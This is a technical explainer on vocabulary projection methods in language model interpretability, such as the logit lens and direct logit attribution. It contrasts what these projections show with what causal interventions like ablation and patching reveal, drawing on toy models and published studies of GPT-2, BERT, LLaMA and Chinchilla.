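# Correlational and Causal Explanation in Vocabulary Projection Methods

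## What is a vocabulary projection?

A vocabulary projection is a method for reading the internal state of a language model as a list of words. A model such as GPT-2 or Llama computes with long vectors of numbers that a person cannot interpret by looking at them. To produce text, every such model has a component that converts a vector into scores over words. A vocabulary projection applies that component to a vector it does not normally process, usually one from the middle of the model.

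Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, rely heavily on these projections. They take little compute, the basic version needs no training, and the resulting words often make sense. It is less clear what the words explain. A list of words describes a vector but doesn't show how the model's behaviour would change if the vector changed, which a causal explanation requires.

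### From text to scores

A model first splits text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Many common words are a single token, while longer or rarer ones take several. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an interpretability tool for non-experts. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

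The model looks up a starting vector for each token, which in the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 coordinates, and passes it through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. Both add their output to the vector they received. If h_ℓ stands for the vector after layer ℓ, then

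h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector that accumulates in this way at each token position is called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands the equation to show that the residual stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added up to that point. The largest GPT-2 makes 96 such additions by the end of its last layer.

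To make its prediction, the model first normalises the final vector by subtracting the average of the coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation, and rescaling and shifting each coordinate by learned amounts. Some newer models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the vector and a token's row is that token's logit, which is large when the two point in roughly the same direction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times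 as probable.

The model does all of this at every position, so it makes a next-token prediction after each token of the prompt. A chat user sees only the predictions made after the prompt's last token.

### The logit lens

Nothing in the arithmetic restricts the final steps to the final layer. The vector after layer 12 has the same 1,600 coordinates as the vector after layer 48, and W_U accepts either. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this out in a blog post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the method the logit lens. For an activation h, meaning any vector that the model computes in the course of a run, the formula is

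softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. The ranked list of tokens that results is the reading of h. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as the prediction the model would make if it skipped all later layers.

The exact calculation varies between papers. Barez and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their formula, and nostalgebraist's plots used it without its learned rescaling. Measuring a word's probability also takes some care, because the vocabulary holds several tokens for what a reader would call one word. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) follows "yes" and "no" through the layers of two model families, and adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, with or without a leading space or capital.

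The main example in nostalgebraist's post runs GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The post applies the lens to the activation at each position and layer and prints the top token in a grid, with positions along the bottom and layers up the side. Above "175", which is followed by "billion" in the actual text, the column at first shows "million" and further up shows a comma, which is GPT-2's final prediction. Above "aut", the first piece of "autoregressive", the lens gives "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses include "enormous" and "massive". The lowest layers often give nonsense.

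According to the post, the readings usually progress from nonsense to guesses of the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses, though some phases are sometimes absent. By the middle layers, the token that GPT-2 ranks first in its final output is usually already near the top of the 50,257 candidates. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) found a more structured sequence on tasks that apply a relation, such as finding a country's capital. The ranks of the relevant words do not change for the first several layers. Then the argument of the relation (the country, say Poland) appears in the reading. At some later layer the reading switches abruptly to the answer, Warsaw, and stays there through the remaining layers.

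Nostalgebraist mainly inferred that GPT-2 forms a fairly good guess somewhere in the middle layers and refines it in the later layers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the lens applied to a starting vector returns the input token. One layer later, that token has dropped from the top of the list, and the reading already resembles the final output more than the input. From this, nostalgebraist speculated that GPT "thinks in predictive space", meaning that it immediately converts inputs into predicted outputs and works on those from then on.

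The post's own examples weaken the second inference. In one, the phrase "when people say plasma" appears twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens at that position ranks "plasma" poorly until the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the earlier word to copy it, as nostalgebraist says, yet the lens showed little sign of it there. After two commenters pointed out a problem with the distance measure behind the claim, nostalgebraist added plots that compare each layer with the input instead of the output. In these plots, the jump after the first layer was much smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of fifty thousand, and the first "plasma" was preserved strikingly well. So information about the input was still in the activations even though the input tokens were no longer at the top of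 the list. The refinement story holds up better, at least as a description of the readings, and nostalgebraist describes the lens as a view of "some of what is going on, not all of it".

This method would not work on every possible model. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors by an arbitrary amount at each layer. Its outputs would be identical, but its intermediate readings would be gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why real models do not behave this way. Layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates stable, and a standard training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These tendencies do not guarantee that a direction has the same meaning at layer 12 as at layer 48. Later methods, including the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations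 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore insert a correcting map before the unembedding.

### Other vectors, same operation

Any vector of the right length can replace h. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey that treats vocabulary projection as a family of methods, covers the main candidates. Besides the residual stream, researchers project the output of a single component, which is called direct logit attribution. The component can be one of the heads that work in parallel in an attention module. In one study, where the model had to supply the correct one of two names in a sentence, the projected outputs of some heads favored the correct name and those of others counted against it.

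Researchers can also project a weight vector. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, and the top tokens for that vector often form a cluster such as "press", "news" and "media". Researchers can do the same with directions they learn from activations. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. If the projection of one direction puts "Food" and "food" at the top, that direction tends to be labelled "food". *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies the logit lens, including the final normalisation, to function vectors, which are another kind of extracted direction.

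These readings look alike but describe different things. An activation belongs to one position in one prompt, while a neuron's weight vector is the same for every prompt. We therefore cannot tell from a reading of the weight vector whether the neuron was active in a particular run, let alone whether its contribution mattered there.

### Alignment, prediction and use

When a reading ranks "Paris" first, three claims are easy to confuse: that the activation is aligned with the word, that the word predicts what the model will output, and that the model uses the information the word stands for. Here, the model "uses" a piece of information if changing it inside the model would change the model's behaviour on the task in question.

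Testing that last claim requires interventions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention as replacing an internal value during a run and observing the effect on the model. Most interventions are of three kinds. Ablation removes a component's output or a direction by replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation to shift the output, for instance from positive to negative sentiment.

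An example from Lincroft and colleagues shows how the three claims differ. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20 on the token "Tower". The model completes a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", with "Rome". Copying the layer-20 activation from "Tower" into the Colosseum run at the same layer changes the output to "Paris".

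The activation aligns more with "France" than with any other token. The projection alone establishes this, because it calculates the alignment directly. The claim is modest, since the formula ranks some token first for every vector, even a random one.

However, "France" is a poor prediction of the output. The next word after "Tower" in such a sentence is "is", and the word that appeared after the patch was "Paris". One case shows little about whether readings predict outputs, which depends on how well the two correlate across many prompts. *Steerable but Not Decodable* measures this by counting how often the correct output token is among the top 1, 5 or 10 tokens at a given layer. An individual reading can rank a token first that the model never outputs, as with "million" in the list above "175", or give a low rank to a token that the model does output, as happened with "plasma" through most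 of the network.

The patch is evidence that something in that activation can turn "Rome" into "Paris". But the user moved the whole vector, including any part unrelated to "France" or "Paris", so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the information associated with either word. To test a word, the user would have to change only the part of the activation aligned with it. The reading can't replace that test. Barez and colleagues write that tokens decoded by the logit lens represent "at most information recoverable from the activation", and Lincroft and colleagues add that information the model does rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

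The claim that a reading predicts the output is often confused with the claim that the model uses the word, probably in part because readings take less computation than interventions. A reading takes one matrix multiplication on an activation from an earlier run, whereas Zhang and colleagues point out that an intervention typically needs a new run for each object tested. A set of prompts and outputs is enough to show that a reading predicts the output. To conclude that the model uses the word, we need to know what to change inside the model and how the output must respond.

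## Why can a word be readable in an activation that the model does not use?

The logit lens multiplies an activation by the unembedding matrix, but later layers multiply it by their own weights, which can respond to different parts of it. A word can therefore rank first in the lens's output even if removing the part of the activation that put it there would not change the model's answer.

### What the lens leaves out

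Take the residual stream h after some middle layer, and let u stand for the sum of everything that the later layers add to it. Then

true logits = W_U norm(h + u)

logit lens = W_U norm(h).

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) describes the logit lens as the formula for the model's output with the later layers' updates set to zero, and calls zero a "somewhat arbitrary" choice. If the later layers add much the same vector on every input, the model may depend on that vector as a constant offset, which the lens omits. This omission probably contributes to a bias measured in GPT-Neo-2.7B. When probabilities are averaged over many texts, the lens's average at most layers differs from the model's final average by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and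 Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite their very different sizes.

Omitting u is more serious than omitting a constant offset, which would be easy to add back, because u depends on h. Every later layer computes its update from the vector it receives, so a change to h affects the logits both directly and indirectly, through u. The lens formula includes only the direct effect.

An activation can also affect the output indirectly, through later layers that read the residual stream with their own matrices. An attention head uses query and key matrices to determine how much one position draws on another, and a value matrix to determine what it copies. An MLP has its own input weights. These matrices need not resemble the unembedding matrix, W_U. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that each layer can apply an arbitrary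 linear transformation when it reads from the stream, and that a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. They also found that in large models the unembedding mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves a lot of room for layers to pass information to one another with little effect on a vocabulary projection.

Whether the model uses a readable word also depends on the word's position. In the Eiffel Tower example, the lens ranked "France" first on the token "Tower". That activation directly affects only the prediction of the word after "Tower". If the prompt goes on to ask a question, "France" can affect the answer only if an attention head at a later position reads it with its key and value matrices.

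### A model with three numbers

A toy example makes the gap concrete. Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates, the vocabulary has two words, and only one layer remains. There is no normalisation. Rome's row of W_U is (0, 1, 0) and Paris's is (1, 0, 0), so Rome's logit is the second coordinate of the final vector and Paris's is the first. The current activation is h = (0, 2, 3), and the remaining layer adds

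(−h₁, h₃ − h₂, 0).

The final vector is therefore (0, h₃, h₃) for any h₁ and h₂. On the original activation, the lens gives Rome 2 and Paris 0. The model gives Rome 3 and Paris 0, so the lens identifies the output correctly. The table also shows three interventions.

| Activation | Lens: Rome, Paris | Model: Rome, Paris |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 3), original | 2, 0 | 3, 0 |
| (0, 0, 3), h₂ set to zero | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
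| (0, 2, 0), h₃ set to zero | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (5, 2, 3), h₁ set to 5 | 2, 5 | 3, 0 |

Setting h₂ to zero removes all of the lens's evidence for Rome but doesn't change the model's output. The lens's reading stays the same when h₃ is set to zero, but the model's probability for Rome falls from 95% to 50%, which makes the two cities equally likely. So the lens predicts the right word from a coordinate that the model doesn't use, and it doesn't detect the coordinate that the model does use. The layer does take h₂ as an input, but only to subtract it, so a nonzero weight on a coordinate doesn't mean that the model uses it.

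Whether testing the lens on enough prompts would expose the problem, as the last row might suggest, depends on which activations the prompts produce. Suppose earlier layers compute one value, s, which is 1 for Italian landmarks and −1 for French ones, and set h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2s and h₃ = 3s. Then the lens gives Rome a logit of 2s, the model gives it 3s, and both give Paris 0. The reading matches the output on every prompt, and the model's logit for Rome is always 1.5 times the lens's. Because no prompt changes h₂ without also changing h₃, only an intervention can change one without the other.

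The example relies on the layer cancelling h₂. If the layer added (0, h₃, 0) instead, Rome's final logit would be 5, and removing h₂ would reduce it to 3. Rome would still be the top word, so whether h₂ counts as used would depend on whether we are explaining the top word or its probability. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory* presents evidence of a similar clean-up in a real four-layer transformer, although exact cancellation looks contrived.

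### Four cases

Being readable and being used are separate properties, so there are four combinations.

| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | The second coordinate after the last layer, which is Rome's logit | h₂ before the last layer |
| **Not readable** | h₃ before the last layer | A fourth coordinate that no later weight touches |

Someone who treats a reading as a list of what the model uses will be right about the top-left and bottom-right cells. In the top-right cell, they will wrongly conclude that the model uses what they read, and in the bottom-left cell, they will miss something it does use.

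*Steerable but Not Decodable* sorts real cases into a grid similar to the table above. A task counts as decodable if, at the best layer, the correct answer is among the lens's top ten tokens for more than 10% of examples. It counts as steerable if adding a function vector produces the correct answer more than 10% of the time. The match with the table is only approximate, because steering shows that an added vector can drive the behaviour, whereas use concerns information that was already in the activation. The paper labels the cell where both tests fail "information absent", which is too strong, because the information may be in directions that W_U does not read and the added vector does not change.

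### In what sense is the logit lens correlational?

A single reading is computed from one vector, so it cannot show a correlation by itself. Correlation becomes relevant when someone uses the word to infer what role it plays in the computation. The evidence is usually that readings agree with outputs, or with some feature of the prompts, over many runs. In the toy model, this agreement is perfect even though the coordinate that produces it has no effect on the output.

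The final layer is an exception. No updates follow it, so u is zero and the lens formula is the model's own last step. W_U and the normalisation are therefore enough to calculate how a change to the final vector affects each logit. The earlier the activation, the more updates follow it, and the less the formula determines its effect on the output.

A method can be correlational even if it has "no trained parameters", which means only that the researcher trained none. The method uses W_U, which the model's training fitted to final-layer vectors rather than intermediate ones. Training no new parameters is still an advantage, because it rules out one way a decoder can mislead, and an earlier debate began with that problem.

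### The debate about probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. A high score may reflect what is in the activations or what the probe learned during its own training. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, a language model. The tags had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

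A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the hidden-layer probe and 26.0 for the linear one. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

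Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes, and researchers have adapted them to new settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching a state will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the chain of thought, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

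The logit lens can't memorise random tags, and *Steerable but Not Decodable* counts this in its favour. But this control task tests only the decoder, so even a perfectly selective probe may recover a property that no later layer uses. Belrose and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang and Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing to warn that probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance, and conclude that such methods need causal tests.

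Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran such a test on BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, projected the activations to remove the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no new classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from what remained. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

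A probe could recover coarse part-of-speech categories (noun, verb and so on) with 92.3% accuracy. Removing this information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. The start of a phrase was also easy to recover, at 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for guessing, but removing it left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property reduced word prediction accuracy.

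Six properties are a small sample for a correlation, and some of the removals were drastic. For grammatical dependencies, removal deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was enough to reduce accuracy to 12.3%. The phrase-start result also comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. The contrast with part of speech still holds, but "unused" here means that removal had almost no effect on one task at one stage of the model.

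### Directions that measure and directions that change

Even at the final layer, where the lens formula is exact, the direction used to read a concept is generally not the direction to add to change it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, work out how the two are related. A concept here is something that can vary on its own, such as male to female, which takes "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman". Write λ for the model's final vector and γ for a word's row of W_U. If γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the other such differences all point the same way, call their shared direction γ_W. Park and colleagues prove that γ_W measures the concept, in the sense that the log-odds of "queen", given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", are a positive multiple of λ·γ_W.

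"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" treats γ_W, the unembedding direction for a concept W, as something like an ideal probe. If French text were mostly about men, a trained probe for gender could learn to use the language as a clue, but the difference between two words' rows in the unembedding matrix would not reflect that correlation.

Changing the concept requires a direction λ_W that, when added to λ, makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French. This means that λ_W·γ_W must be positive and λ_W·γ_Z must be zero for every independent concept Z. The measuring direction γ_W often fails the second condition. Suppose that, in two dimensions, γ_W = (1, 0) measures gender and γ_Z = (1, 1) measures language. Adding (1, 0) to λ raises both the gender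 and language scores by 1, so the model also becomes more likely to answer in French. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged.

Park and colleagues connect the two directions with an inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product between two words' rows has no special standing here. One can multiply every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by the inverse of its transpose, and the model's probabilities will all stay the same while the angles between words change. They instead look for an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular, and prove that it converts each measuring direction into the matching changing direction. Assuming that independent concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen vocabulary words, they arrive at the formula

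λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U. In the two-dimensional example, a covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), as it should. The assumption allows a whole family of inner products, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for singling out this one.

They tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For every concept except "thing to part", the word pairs lined up along a common direction. For the prompt "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the male-to-female direction put "Queen" first, and at three times that amount "king" was no longer in the top five. The same direction left the odds of "King" against "king" roughly constant, so it changed gender without changing capitalisation.

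*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular directions found in this line of work appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. This makes perpendicularity weaker evidence of meaningful structure, but it doesn't affect the algebra that separates measuring a concept from changing it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that changing one concept will inevitably affect others when there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, three independent concepts can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

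Park and colleagues do not cover intermediate layers, where the effect of adding a direction also depends on what the later layers do with it. The covariance formula alone therefore cannot predict the effect in those layers. Even so, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of earlier work adopts the hypothesis that concepts are linear directions mainly as an assumption that justifies linear tools, including probes and steering vectors.

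### Why would a model keep information it does not use?

One might object that readable but unused information should be rare. Training adjusts every weight to improve predictions, and the residual stream has limited capacity, so information still present at layer 20 is presumably there because a later layer uses it.

Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer actively deletes it. Deletion requires weights that compute the negative of what was written, and training favors such weights only if the leftover information interferes with later computation. It sometimes does, because the stream has limited space. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. This creates pressure to free up space, but does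 not guarantee that training will remove all the leftover information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

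In a second experiment, they inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the task, at random into half of a set of artificial strings. One could still tell from the trained model's activations, well above chance, whether a string contained a "c". Models with smaller internal vectors retained less of this irrelevant information and did the task equally well, so limited space does have some of the effect the objection predicts. The models were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, much smaller than today's language models.

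Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under standard conditions a transformer language model almost surely gives every prompt a different final vector at its last token. In principle, that vector therefore determines the entire prompt, including the parts that are irrelevant to the next word. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. They also recovered 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, given the activations at every position in one layer. But the differences between vectors can be tiny, and the closest two in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart. The theorem shows that the information is present, but it may not be in a form that a later layer could use or that a lens would show as a word.

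Information can also remain in an activation after the model has finished using it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which would explain why removing them from later layers did no harm. Alternatively, the model may use the information for another task. The activation on "Tower" has to support both the prediction of the next word and anything that later positions draw from it, and a word that is not used for one of these may be essential for the other.

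The objection is strongest for the information that the logit lens detects. Most leftovers are harmless because they barely change the logits when multiplied by W_U, but a leftover aligned with a word raises that word's logit unless a later layer cancels or outweighs it. Training therefore discourages such leftovers from reaching the final layer, though later layers can still cancel or outweigh those in a middle layer. This may partly explain why *Steerable but Not Decodable* found far fewer tasks that were decodable but not steerable than tasks that were steerable but not decodable.

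## Does a component's projected contribution count as a causal effect?

A component's projected contribution is a causal effect in one specific sense. Direct logit attribution projects the output of a single component, such as an attention head. It ignores the later layers, as the logit lens does, but its result has an exact causal meaning, which is the component's effect on a logit when nothing else in the model responds to it.

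### Deriving the direct effect

Let h₀ be the starting vector at the last position of a prompt, and let c₁ to c_n be the vectors that the attention heads and MLPs add to it. The final residual stream vector is their sum:

h = h₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n.

The final normalisation divides this vector by a number σ, which measures its size. The other steps of the normalisation are linear, so we can fold them into the token's row of W_U and write w for the result. Leaving out a constant, the token's logit is

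logit = (h₀·w + c₁·w + … + c_n·w) / σ.

The term c_j·w/σ is the direct logit attribution of component j. Now replace c_j with some other vector c_j′, and keep σ and all the other terms as they were. Everything cancels except

change in logit = (c_j′ − c_j)·w / σ.

If c_j′ is zero, the logit falls by exactly the attribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) derive this result in *The Hydra Effect* and identify it with the direct effect of causal inference. The formula gives the intervention's outcome, so there is no need to run it. However, σ must come from the model's actual run. The ordinary logit lens would instead divide the component's output by that output's own size, which gives a different number.

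*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared projections with interventions on the direct path. It replaced what a component sends directly to the logits with the component's output on a second set of prompts, and left the other paths unchanged. The results matched the projections except in magnitude.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose A is an earlier component and B a later one that reads the residual stream after A has added to it. A can affect the logit along two paths:

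```
A ------------> logit
A ----> B ----> logit
```

McGrath and colleagues define three effects of changing A's output:

- The total effect is the change in the logit when B recomputes its output from the changed stream. An ordinary ablation measures this.
- The direct effect is the change when B keeps its original output.
- The indirect effect is the change when A keeps its original output and B takes the output it would have had if A had changed.

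As long as σ stays fixed, the contributions add, so the total effect is the sum of the other two. The table gives four invented cases of removing A, with all figures in logits.

| What B does | A adds | B adds, with A | B adds, without A | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores A | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Erases part of A | 2 | −1.4 | 0 | −2 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Backs A up | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | −2 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
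| Relays A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Direct logit attribution gives A a score of 2 in each of the first three cases, although removing A lowers the output by 2 logits in one of them and by 0.6 in the others. In the last case, it gives A a score of zero, but removing A still lowers the output by 2 logits. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found a real example of this last case in a Gemma model. Some late attention heads had no direct attribution, yet ablating them changed the model's preference between signs because they acted through later MLPs.

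Removing A has the same effect whether B erases part of A's contribution or acts as its backup, but the two models work differently. If B erases, A and B together normally add only 0.6 to the logit, so A's score of 2 overstates what reaches the output. If B is a backup, A's full 2 logits reach the output, and B does nothing until A is removed.

Effects on predictions at later positions are always indirect, because, as in the Eiffel Tower example, they have to pass through an attention head.

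### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear sign that abl
ation and attribution could give different results came from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the Name Mover Heads, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while two others lower it. When the researchers ablated the Name Movers, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy the name instead. Attribution on the intact model would give these backup heads low scores, and ablating the Name Movers would understate the Name Movers' importance.

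"Direct" has more than one meaning in this literature. Wang and colleagues count a path from a head to the logits as direct if it avoids other attention heads, even if it runs through an MLP. By the definitions above, any effect that passes through the MLP is indirect.

McGrath and colleagues made the comparison systematically in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and gave every attention and MLP layer two scores for the model's top-ranked token. They got one score by projecting the layer's output and the other by resample ablation, which replaces that output with the one the same layer computed on a different prompt. They drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts because results varied a lot from one replacement to another.

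For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that ablation gave a smaller score than projection, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two scores correlated poorly except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as in the relay case.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and projected the outputs of all later layers again. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top token also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect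 of the ablated attention layer accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' response, nearly all of which came from the MLPs.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models develop backup components because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without it.

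Both scores can be correct despite their low correlation, because they measure different quantities. The difference between them is the effect of everything downstream of the component.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned that gap into a measure for individual heads:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is gone and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the terms used above, this is the indirect effect plus whatever comes from a change in σ.

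One study ablated heads in several model families, up to the size of Llama-7B, on ordinary text instead of a single task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Ablating a head sometimes raised the correct logit. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to the effect of ablation on that token.

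Part of the repair came from the normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream makes the final vector smaller, so σ falls and every remaining contribution counts for more. If S is the original value of σ and S′ the value after the ablation, then for a head with nothing after it

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

If a logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and σ shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in the scaling factor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect without any component compensating. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head mattered most, this mechanism offset around 30% of its direct effect on average in many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication.

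They traced another part to individual MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's contribution and do so less once it is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible differed between prompts.

### An early head whose output disappears

In these studies, researchers saw erasure mostly by ablating something and watching the rest of the model respond. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one head's output through an undisturbed run of GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream. The head is L0H2, which means head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero. For a residual stream vector a and the head's output b, they calculated

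projection ratio = a·b / ‖b‖²,

which is 1 when the stream contains the whole of b and 0 when it contains nothing in that direction.

The ratio was about 1 from when L0H2 wrote its output until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after layer 2's attention heads. Six of those eight heads added vectors pointing opposite to L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from what the heads read through their value matrices. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

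Direct logit attribution counts L0H2's full output, most of which never reaches the end of the model. Janiak and colleagues measured attribution to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens across 30 samples of training text. L0H2's attribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the erasing heads' attribution that depended on L0H2, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

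They then looked for tokens that align with L0H2's output and wrote a prompt for each, so that the model would predict it:

| Prompt | Top token | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class whose next line begins with "def" | __ (two underscores) | get | 3.02 |
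| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

On each of the four prompts, L0H2 had a substantial attribution in favour of the top token. Its attribution hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues gave it input from 300 unrelated texts instead. The head favours "bottom" over "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard, so the first result doesn't show that it identifies "bottom" as the counterpart of "top". When they did the same with the head that had the highest attribution on each prompt, those attributions changed drastically.

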